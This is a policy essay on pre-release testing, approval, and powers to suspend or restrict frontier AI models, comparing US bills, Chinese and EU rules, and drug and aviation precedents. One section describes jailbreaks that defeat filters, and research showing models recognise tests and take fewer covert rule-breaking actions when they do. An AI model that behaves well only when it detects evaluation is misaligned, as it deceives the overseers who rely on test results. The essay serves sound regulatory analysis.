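Suppose a tester recruits 40 people without training in biology and asks them to complete a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in producing a pathogen. Half of them can use the model. Nine of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with five of the 20 without it.

The success rate is 20 percentage points higher with the model, but the groups are small, so the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) is wide, from about −9 to +49 points. The model might triple a novice's chance of success, or it might make no difference.

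| Legal test | What someone must show | Who bears the burden | What happens after this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Tests show that the drug is safe | Company | No release |
| High-risk medical devices | Reasonable assurance that benefits outweigh risks | Company | No release without further evidence |
| Aircraft systems | Catastrophic failure is extremely improbable | Company | No certificate |
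| SB 1047 | The model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | State, in court | Release, unless the state can prove its case another way |
| Anthropic's draft | The model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of the listed harms | Commerce Department, in court | Release |

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. Detecting a true difference of 20 points with 80 percent probability would take about 85 people in each group. A developer has a strong reason to pay for a study that large if it cannot release its model without a clear answer. If an unclear answer allows the release, the study could only hurt the developer. The government could run the study itself, but it has less money and would be starting later.

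The best argument against putting the burden of proof on developers is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use. A strict standard could keep useful models off the market indefinitely while people downloaded less examined ones from abroad. The law can partly address this by defining narrowly what the developer must show, for example that the release will not give novices substantially more help with biological weapons than they can already get.

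Under medical device law, the manufacturer must make the case for a device before approval, but the burden shifts to the FDA once the device is on the market. The FDA can then suspend the approval only if it finds a "reasonable probability" that continued distribution would cause death or serious harm to health. When the FDA denies approval, it must, where practicable, tell the applicant what would make the device approvable, which can include more research.

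A similar split would suit AI, with the burden of proof depending on the screening results. If a model scored clearly low on the dangerous tasks, the government would need evidence of danger to hold it back. If the score was high or ambiguous, the developer would have to show that its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The novices' study would then lead to more testing at the developer's expense, with the model on hold until the results came in or the deadline passed.

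### What a clean run proves

Testing can never show that a failure is impossible, but it can put an upper limit on how often failures occur. Suppose a tester tries to get past a model's safeguards n times, each attempt is independent of the others, and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

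(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So a tester needs about 300 clean trials to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, about 3,000 for 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow up to 1,000 harmful requests to succeed in a year if users made ten million. This method is impractical for aviation's target, which would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need more than 800 years to fly that many hours.

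Aircraft engineers can estimate very low failure rates from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. AI developers can seldom do this, because a neural network has no separate components with known failure rates, and two filters trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same requests. A statute that required a one-in-a-billion failure rate from AI models would therefore set a target that nobody could check.

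Requiring zero failures can also reject a model that meets the limit. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 trials, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A better rule would let the tester run more trials after a failure. With one failure, about 47,000 trials in total are enough to support the same claim. The tester should set the rule for extra trials beforehand, because a developer that can keep testing until the results look good could eventually pass by chance.

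Cost also limits what a tester can show. Software can make 30,000 attempts fairly cheaply, but they may be variations on a few ideas. A human expert who spent an hour on each attempt would need about 15 years of full-time work.

### Attackers who adapt and models that recognise tests

All of this arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what will happen after release. Attackers undermine both assumptions because they learn from each failure and share what works. Thirty thousand failed attempts with known jailbreaks give little information about a new one that somebody invents after months of trying. The new jailbreak may work nearly every time for everyone who copies it.

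An attacker without a new idea can still succeed by trying many times. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and the attacker makes 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent.

Aircraft certification mostly avoids this problem. The FAA's guidance covers outside events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of these events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. The past frequency of storms is a reasonable guide to the future, but the frequency of successful attacks on a model can change suddenly because attackers search for weaknesses.

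A more useful measure for AI safeguards is how much effort it takes to defeat them. Safes are already rated this way. A safe with the American TL-30 rating has kept out expert testers using specified tools for 30 minutes of working time. An AI tester could report that a skilled team spent 500 hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous requests. A better-funded team might still succeed, but the deciding authority could compare 500 hours with the resources of the attackers it is worried about.

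Models that recognise tests create a different difficulty. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model did clearly better than chance but worse than the humans it was compared with. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test. Experiments that changed this awareness suggested that it partly caused the better behaviour.

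Running more trials does not help if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, because even 30,000 clean trials would show only that it behaves well in tests. Testers can make scenarios more realistic by building them from records of real use, and can compare the model's behaviour with and without clues that it is in a test. They can also keep testing after release. For dangerous abilities, they can briefly train the model on the task, which often reveals skill it had not shown. A statute should require the tester to report any signs that the model recognised the tests, and should let the deciding authority give those results less weight.

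### China's pass marks

China already has a binding requirement for assessment before release, and it relies on pass marks. Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the Interim Measures of 2023 cover public generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". This description is broad enough to include most public chatbots. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

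China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the method in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, largely carried it over and took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but providers use it to prepare their filings. They build banks of test questions, draw random samples, and check the answers:

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
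|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

The content questions must cover 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of state power and other breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, and violations of privacy and other personal rights. Much of the standard therefore tests whether a chatbot's answers are politically and legally acceptable. Carvao describes the whole system as deeply tied to information control.

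Still, the method lets a developer run the tests itself and get a rough idea of whether it will pass before filing. The third test is particularly useful because it stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. An American law could use a similar test to detect safeguards that block legitimate medical or security work.

But the pass marks measure frequency and take little account of severity. A service can pass the content test with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable if the answers are rude remarks but disastrous if they are working instructions for making a pathogen. The tests cover the model as the public will use it, and do not measure how much it could help a skilled attacker who got past its refusals, or whether it might evade its developer's control. The Interim Measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally. Providers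 can also write their own test questions, so they can choose ones their models can handle.

### Safety cases

The law could require a safety case instead of a pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to explain how they would control the main hazards on each installation, and could not operate it until the regulator accepted the explanation.

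Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They described four main kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well despite being able to cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to support with today's tests. As models improve, developers can no longer make that argument and have to defend their safeguards instead.

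A developer might claim that offering a model through a hosted service will not greatly increase criminals' ability to attack networks, even though the model completes 12 of 20 simulated network break-ins when it does not refuse. To support the claim, the developer might present evidence that a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests and that monitoring catches nine in ten of those that get through. If both figures are correct, one harmful request in 1,000 gets past both the filter and the monitoring.

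That figure is correct only if the two safeguards fail independently. An attacker who disguises a break-in as routine security work might get past both, in which case monitoring adds almost nothing and the rate is closer to 1 in 100. Separate pass marks for the filter and the monitoring would not reveal this dependence. In a safety case, the developer has to state the assumption of independence, so the tester can try to disprove it.

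The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and wants it to succeed. In 2006 a fire brought down a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his 2009 review of the accident, Charles Haddon-Cave found that it had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

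An AI statute could reduce that risk by requiring the developer to include the strongest evidence against its own argument, and the tester to write a separate case for refusing release. The deciding authority would have to explain in writing which case it accepted. This takes more time and skill than checking a score, so it would suit only the few models that reach full review. Pass marks could remain as a minimum that no safety case could override.

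### Whether approval can work before the tests are settled

The most serious objection to a release gate is that the science of testing is too immature to support binding decisions. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined this objection with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system where the government requires a minimum of experiments and grants or refuses a licence based at least partly on the results.

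Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why simply copying this system would work badly for frontier AI. A drug is a definite product, while a model changes and becomes part of other software. Many companies may share responsibility for building, modifying and deploying a model, and the risks can spread from one to another. Most important for the standard of evidence, people do not know enough about the possible harms to assign them reliable probabilities. Drug trials can measure heart attacks because researchers agree on what a heart attack is and how to count them, but testers have not agreed on what to count when they want to know whether a model might escape human control.

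Carpenter and Ezell argued that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of the problems with approval. That suggests starting with weaker duties and adding approval later.

Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint. There are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and even tests for cyber and biological dangers lack a common method. The blueprint's evaluations would be tests for "severe risk", a term it does not define. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

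Others conclude that government should rely on disclosure for now. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but he also called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences.

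If lawmakers wait for stronger evidence, sudden leaps in capability could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Disclosure does not avoid the measurement problem, because a developer's report on a dangerous ability is only as reliable as the test behind it.

Drug regulation suggests that a government can require approval before testing methods are settled. In 1938, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, ten years before the streptomycin trial that helped make randomised experiments standard in medicine. It added the "substantial evidence" test for effectiveness in 1962, but the FDA did not publish detailed criteria for adequate and well-controlled studies until 1970. The need for approval gave companies a reason to improve their trials.

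The comparison with drug regulation has a limit. Regulators learned a great deal from drugs that injured people, and most of those disasters ended when doctors stopped prescribing the drug. Nobody can run a trial of an engineered pandemic, and a first mistake might do much more harm. Early AI standards are therefore less reliable than early drug standards were, but releasing models without any standard is also more dangerous.

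One option is to use provisional standards. The tester would publish the best available protocol for each danger, along with its known weaknesses, and the deciding authority would treat the results as strong but not conclusive evidence. The FDA can already withdraw a drug's approval when tests by new methods, considered with the earlier evidence, indicate that the drug "is not shown to be safe". An AI statute could likewise let the authority reopen an earlier decision based on a new test.

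Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps. The device provisions of the U.S. Code allow the FDA, in some cases, to accept evidence other than well-controlled studies if qualified experts can "fairly and responsibly" conclude from it that a device will work. But AI experts disagree more than device engineers do, and a president could appoint a panel to get the answer he wanted. A statute on AI testing should therefore require each expert to give written reasons and the deciding authority to record dissents.

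Periodic revision is difficult because, as Khan points out, an agency cannot rewrite binding requirements at will. It has to propose each change, invite public comments and give reasons, which could easily take longer than developing a new model.

The FAA's approach could avoid this problem. Its binding rule sets the safety objective, its guidance describes one acceptable way to meet it, and a manufacturer may propose another. An AI agency could similarly issue its test protocols as guidance and update them every few months without changing the legal standard. The agency would have to consider alternatives seriously, since a court may strike down guidance that an agency enforces as if it were a binding rule. Guidance can also become outdated. The FAA did not replace its 1988 version until 2024. Congress could prevent this by making each AI protocol expire after a year unless the tester renewed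 it.

The objection is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A simulated break-in has a clear result, because the model either gets into the network or does not. Biological tests are less direct, but a study of novices in a laboratory can still provide useful evidence. According to Carvao, CAISI found vulnerabilities in its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies later patched them. This shows that imperfect tests can find real problems, but not that they are good enough to justify blocking a model.

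Congress could reflect these differences by allowing refusals on cyber and biological grounds from the start. For loss of control and recursive self-improvement, it could require fixed precautions until better measurements exist. The FAA does something similar for emergency evacuations, which vary too much for engineers to calculate a meaningful probability of failure, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. For AI, the equivalents might be isolated computers, tight limits on what a model can change, and human approval before the model helps train its successor.

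## Powers to delay, condition, block or withdraw a model

A deciding authority needs powers between approving a model and banning it. With only those two options, it will sometimes approve a model that needed better safeguards, or ban one that a small change would have made acceptable. The proposals range from publishing test results to taking a released model off the market, and they differ in who would hold these powers. The table includes the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

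| Proposal | Who acts | On what finding | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Any risk found in its evaluation | None; the developer publishes the findings and its response |
| Secure AI Act | NSA | None needed | 21-day wait, then release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Secretary of Energy | Developer has not taken part in testing | No deployment until it does |
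| American AI Security Act | NSA | Model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Release generally waits for the NSA's recommended changes |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Not settled | Model is unsafe | Release blocked |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of up to 90 |
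| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Model is too dangerous | Shutdown or slowdown |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the bill's thresholds | Suspension |

### Publishing the findings

OpenAI's blueprint leaves every release decision to the developer. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend mitigations, but could not block their release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Khan compares this to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement attached, and says it is not really a gate.

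Disclosure can still change what a developer does. A bank choosing between two models will probably avoid the one with an unanswered security warning, and a developer that ignored a warning will have trouble defending itself in a later lawsuit. But customers care most about risks to themselves. The bank loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger produce a pathogen, and Khan points out that later liability does not undo the harm. She also sees a benefit in the design, since no single government censor stands between a company and the public.

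### Holding a model until the tester has access

Two Senate bills would hold back a release only for procedural reasons. Under Warner's Secure AI Act, the developer could release the model after the 21-day wait, whatever the NSA found. King & Spalding note that the bill has no process for resolving disagreements over the test results.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would bar a developer from deploying an advanced system unless it takes part in the Department of Energy's testing programme. The developer would also have to hand over the materials the Secretary requests, which may include code, training data and weights. The Department would give the developer a formal report on the risks, but could not block a release because of them.

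The Secretary might still be able to delay a release under this bill. A developer is in breach until it has supplied the "materials and information necessary to carry out the program", and the bill does not limit how many requests the Secretary may make. The bill also doesn't define what counts as taking part, so a developer could argue that enrolling is enough, while the Secretary could insist that the tests be finished. Congress should specify that the hold ends when the tester has received everything on a fixed list, and require the tester to confirm receipt in writing within a few days.

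The programme would close after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A time limit suits a bill meant to gather evidence for a permanent system, but if Congress did nothing, the only federal hold on releases would end when the programme did.

### Requiring changes before release

The American AI Security Act has the same agency test the model and prescribe the remedy. According to MeriTalk, deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so they would work more like orders. If the NSA found that a model writes malware when a user describes the request as a school exercise, it could recommend retraining the filter and limiting what new accounts can do. The developer could release the model after making both changes.

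The NSA could recommend something impossible, such as making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It would then in effect have refused the release without having to justify a refusal. The Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rules, could require each recommendation to address a documented test result and specify how the developer can show compliance. Developers should also be able to propose a different fix that works equally well.

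The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to respond to its auditor's recommendations, but the bill itself would not require the developer to carry them out. The U.S. House text would require the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until those rules exist, an auditor's main recourse against a developer that refuses to make changes would be to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

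The plan from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would let the government order corrections. Such an order could require a repair without suspending the whole model, which would make it useful for problems that are serious but not catastrophic. The eventual bill will have to specify which official can give the order and what finding it requires.

### What foreign-investment agreements show about conditions

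The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Only the President can prohibit a purchase, but the committee can let a risky one go ahead under a mitigation agreement. The buyer might have to keep certain data in the United States, appoint a security officer acceptable to the government, or pay for an outside monitor.

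By law, the committee can use these conditions only if it determines that they resolve the security concern, considering whether they are likely to work and whether officials can verify and enforce them. An AI statute should copy this test. A condition such as "Give the model only to the organisations on this list" would pass, because an inspector could compare the list with the developer's access logs. The test would rule out "Take reasonable steps to prevent misuse", since an inspector would not know what to look for.

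Even clear conditions are hard to police. T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is German, signed a mitigation agreement with CFIUS in 2018 over its merger with Sprint. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and for reporting some incidents late, which delayed the committee's investigation. The penalty was the largest in the committee's history, but less than 0.1 percent of the company's annual revenue.

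Mitigation agreements also tend to last a long time, and CFIUS was monitoring more than 200 of them at the end of 2023. A presidential memorandum in February 2025 criticised open-ended agreements and called for concrete actions that companies can finish within a set time. The criticism applies even more to AI, because a limit that makes sense for the most capable model may be pointless a year later, when several competitors offer the same abilities. Each release condition should therefore expire after about six months unless the deciding authority renews it based on new evidence.

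### Limiting who gets the model

A staged release gives a model to a few users first and to others later. Sexton recommends that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get access first, so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also limit a model to particular people, purposes or means of access, which is more precise than the nationality rule Commerce used in June.

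American drug regulators have long approved some dangerous drugs on the condition that access is restricted. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960. In 1998 the FDA approved it to treat a complication of leprosy, but only through a controlled programme. Doctors and pharmacies had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA express power to require such programmes for other dangerous drugs. The restrictions must be commensurate with the specific risk and must not unduly burden patients' access.

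Regulators can also lift the restrictions. For years, American patients could get clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, only if their blood-test results were on file, because it can dangerously reduce white blood cell counts. In 2025 the FDA decided this requirement was no longer necessary. Doctors still monitor patients' blood, but pharmacies no longer need the results before supplying the drug.

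It is less clear how well these programmes work. In 2013 the health department's inspector general reviewed 49 of them and reported that the FDA had judged only seven to be meeting all their goals. Nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments left out information the FDA had requested. An AI regulator that relied on developers to report on their own restrictions could expect similar gaps.

Restricted access can also protect a company from competition. Some drug manufacturers cited their safety programmes when they refused to sell samples to generic manufacturers that needed them for testing. In 2019 Congress gave generic manufacturers a right to sue for the samples. An AI developer that is allowed to serve only "trusted" customers could likewise exclude competitors, and an official who chooses the customers could favour political allies. The deciding authority should therefore publish the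 criteria for each stage and admit any organisation that meets them.

A workable schedule might give access only to hospitals, banks and electricity companies for the first 30 days, then to business customers whose identity the developer has checked, and then to the public. The authority would set the stages and their dates when it approved the release, and each stage would begin on its date unless testing or early use had revealed a specified problem. If stages did not begin automatically, a temporary restriction could become permanent because nobody made the next decision.

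### Refusing a release

None of the introduced bills in the table gives an agency a clear power to refuse a release after a routine review. The draft by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar comes closest. It would let the government block certain models judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. When Stan wrote in September, the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have.

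Sexton argues that a model that fails its review should not be released to the public. That is hard to dispute if failure means no available safeguard would reduce the danger enough. If a safeguard would reduce it enough, requiring that safeguard does less harm than blocking the model, because the public still gets the model's benefits.

He also wants decisions to be time-bound and as reversible as possible. A refusal can become outdated. If a model is dangerous because it finds flaws in widely used hospital software, the danger falls once hospitals have installed the fixes. If another company publishes an equally capable model, refusing the first one achieves little. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit for final emergency orders would also suit refusals, with each renewal requiring a new finding.

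A refusal should also cover risky internal deployment. A developer that cannot sell a model has a stronger reason to use it inside the company, perhaps to write code or help build the next model. Internal use may be acceptable if the danger is that people might misuse the model, since the company can watch its own staff, but a ban on public release leaves much of the problem in place if the danger is that the model might escape control.

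### Suspending a model already in use

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under this wording, the risk must be imminent but the harm apparently need not be, so the power might cover a model's help with a slow pathogen project, which Anthropic's draft might not cover.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If there was no time, the Secretary could act at once but would have to explain why in writing and offer that chance promptly afterwards. A second provisional order against the same activity would need materially different facts, so the Secretary could not reissue the first one every 45 days. The Act sets no limit on how often the Secretary could renew a final order.

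The Secretary could use this power before or after a launch, but might not hear about the launch in time because the FRONTIER Act lets developers publish their report on a new model on the day they deploy it. Adding Warner's 21-day notice to the bill would give the Secretary time to act.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the emergency power to Homeland Security, which would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that companies would have to build the capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. This technical requirement is the bill's most useful idea, because an order to suspend a model within an hour would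 achieve little if the developer had copies running in dozens of data centres and no quick way to stop them. Throttling could also spare customers some of the disruption of a sudden shutdown, for instance by turning off a model's ability to act on other computers while it continues to answer questions.

Anthropic's June framework, which is broader than its later draft bill, would let an agency seek remedies for four kinds of violation. Three concern the review process: missing reports or evaluations, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, and an evaluator without enough time or access. The fourth arises when the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict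 models already in use.

Anthropic also offers lawmakers an option that would prevent the agency from acting on "its own assessment of risk". This would make political abuse harder, but if CAISI found a danger that a qualified private evaluator had missed, the agency could do nothing about it. It would be safer to let the agency act on a documented CAISI result after a second team had reproduced it.

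### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission many of these powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

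Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties under the Act, to implement mitigations if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding, much as CFIUS does with a mitigation agreement.

These requests have legal force because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring them. The maximum is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that denies access for an evaluation or supplies misleading information.

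These rules do not require prior approval. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but it does not have to wait for a reply before putting the model on the European market. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also prepare a safety report before launch, but they do not need approval either. If the AI Office does not act because it is understaffed or has not noticed a problem, the release lawfully goes ahead.

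The European system therefore works like an emergency power with broader grounds. The Commission need not find that a catastrophe is imminent, and Article 93 sets no maximum length for a restriction. But the Commission may need months to gather documents, evaluate a model and discuss measures with the developer, and the model stays on sale during that time. An American statute could borrow the Commission's rights of access and binding commitments, and add a rule that a covered model may not launch until its review ends.

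### Detecting a breach

An official cannot tell from outside whether a company has weakened a filter or admitted unapproved customers, so enforcing release conditions also requires logs and surprise checks.

Warner's bill relies on a public registry in which developers can attest that they submitted a model for testing. NIST would tell the Attorney General about any model released without the required access. This should work for well-known products, since NIST can compare the registry with the models on sale. But NIST could miss a capable model that a small company sells to a few clients. The bill also sets no fine for failing to register.

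Employees are often the first to know about a hidden breach. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous reporting channels and ban retaliation against people who report in good faith. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially and require developers to report them within 72 hours. The Act's definition of these incidents covers stolen weights and loss of control but not breaches of release conditions, though adding them would be a small change.

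### What a breach would cost

A penalty deters a company only if breaking the rule costs more than it earns. Consider a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day:

| Law or proposal | Penalty | Size for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act | At least $100,000 a day | About 0.1 percent of daily revenue |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | About 0.9 percent of daily revenue |
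| FRONTIER Act, for breaking an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day | Up to about 9 percent of daily revenue |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3 percent of annual turnover | Up to $1.2 billion, or 11 days' revenue |

The Secure AI Act's fine of $100,000 a day would take almost 33 years to reach $1.2 billion. The amounts in the two Senate bills are minimums, so a court could impose more, but neither bill specifies how to choose a higher figure.

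A developer's total revenue overstates what it would gain by launching a model early, because it still earns money from its other models during a delay. Suppose a new model adds 5 percent to revenue, or about $5.5 million a day. Launching it 21 days early would bring in an extra $115 million. The minimum fine for those 21 days would be $2.1 million under the Secure AI Act and $21 million under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. Even the larger fine would be less than a fifth of the gain in this example, although Biometric Update expects $1 million a day to deter even the largest companies.

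The Secure AI Act's seven-day grace period also lets a developer avoid the fine. A company could launch without notice, sell the model until the letter arrived, and then comply without paying anything. Congress should limit the grace period to developers who made an honest mistake about whether the law covers their model.

Under Warner's text, a developer that does not comply in time is fined for each day its model is available without the NSA's security guidance. A developer that handed over its model late but kept it on sale would continue to be fined until the guidance arrived, and the NSA has no deadline for sending it. The fine should stop accruing once the NSA has had full access for 21 days.

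Fines based on revenue would work better because they grow with the company. A fine of 1 percent of annual revenue would cost the developer in the example $400 million. Even with a 50 percent chance of getting caught, its expected fine for launching early would be $200 million, well above the $115 million it would gain. In its framework, Anthropic favours civil penalties that rise with global revenue and with repeated violations. Revenue-based fines also need a minimum, like the EU's €15 million, because a percentage of revenue would not deter a laboratory that has not sold anything yet.

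An injunction, a court order to stop, constrains a company more than most fines do. A rich company can treat a fixed fine as the price of an early launch, but a company that defies an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep increasing the penalties until it obeys. Under the FRONTIER Act, the court would have to order compliance once the Attorney General showed that someone had broken an emergency order or was about to. The Attorney General would not need to prove irreparable harm, which courts usually require before granting an injunction. Anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could also face up to ten years in prison, a risk executives are less likely to accept than a fine.

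### Why withdrawal fails for published weights

All these powers work best while the model runs on computers that the developer controls. In June, Anthropic could switch off two models for every user, but it could not have recalled their weights if it had published them.

In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights stayed easy to find, and other developers built many new models from them.

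An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and acted together with them. An unrelated person who had downloaded the weights before the order would probably not be bound, and someone abroad could ignore it anyway. The Secure AI Act has a similar gap. A developer must withdraw its model from commerce to avoid the fine, which may be impossible if other companies are already selling copies.

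A kill switch does not help either, because anyone who has the weights can run them with software that lacks it. Removing the model from popular download sites and American cloud services would still make casual misuse harder, but it would not stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy.

The deciding authority therefore has to make its most careful decision before the weights are published. For models with high screening scores, the law could require several months of hosted access first, so that problems can emerge while the developer can still shut the model down. The developer would then have to show that the model was acceptable even without its safeguards. Open-weight developers would object that the delay loses them customers and keeps independent researchers from examining the model. Giving researchers early access in a secure environment would partly answer that objection.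 Developers would still lose sales, so the delay should apply only to models whose test results justify it.

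## Deadlines and what happens when they pass

An agency that can keep a model off the market until it finishes a review can block the model by never finishing. The effect is the same as a refusal, but no official has to sign a decision or defend it. A deadline limits this risk, but reviewers who run out of time may let through a model they have only partly tested. How well a statute handles both risks depends on when the clock starts, what stops it, how often the agency can extend the deadline, and what happens by default if the review is unfinished when time runs out.

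### Starting and stopping the clock

The review period should start only when the tester has a complete submission. If it started with the first file, a developer could send weights that do not run and use up half of a 30-day review fixing them. The FDA avoids this by taking up to 60 days to check whether a drug application is complete enough to review. For an AI model, a few days would be enough for this check if the statute has a fixed list of required materials. If the tester raises no objection in that time, the review period should count from the day of submission.

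That last rule matters because officials can also abuse a completeness check. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission started another 60 days. The FDA had still not cleared the drug when doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to birth defects in late 1961. Kelsey's caution was justified, but an official with a grudge could have used the same method to delay a harmless drug.

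Delays that the developer causes should stop the clock. If the tester asks for missing records and the developer takes ten days to find them, those days should not count toward the deadline. A broken server at the tester's own laboratory should not stop the clock, since the developer can do nothing about it.

The statute also needs a rule for government shutdowns. The law on foreign-investment reviews pauses the deadlines when Congress fails to fund the government, whereas merger waiting periods have kept running through shutdowns. The shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, so a 30-day AI review could have started and expired while the tester's staff were furloughed.

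### The periods in the bills

Warner's Secure AI Act has the shortest period, 21 calendar days (about 15 working days). The period is counted back from the planned launch, and the bill provides no extension. King & Spalding point out that the bill does not address unfinished tests. Since release never depends on the results, the developer could presumably launch anyway.

The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, and New Jersey 101.5 reports that it allows one 30-day extension. If the government misses the deadline, the developer may deploy, according to MeriTalk. Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and set a 45-day period. He introduced it with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

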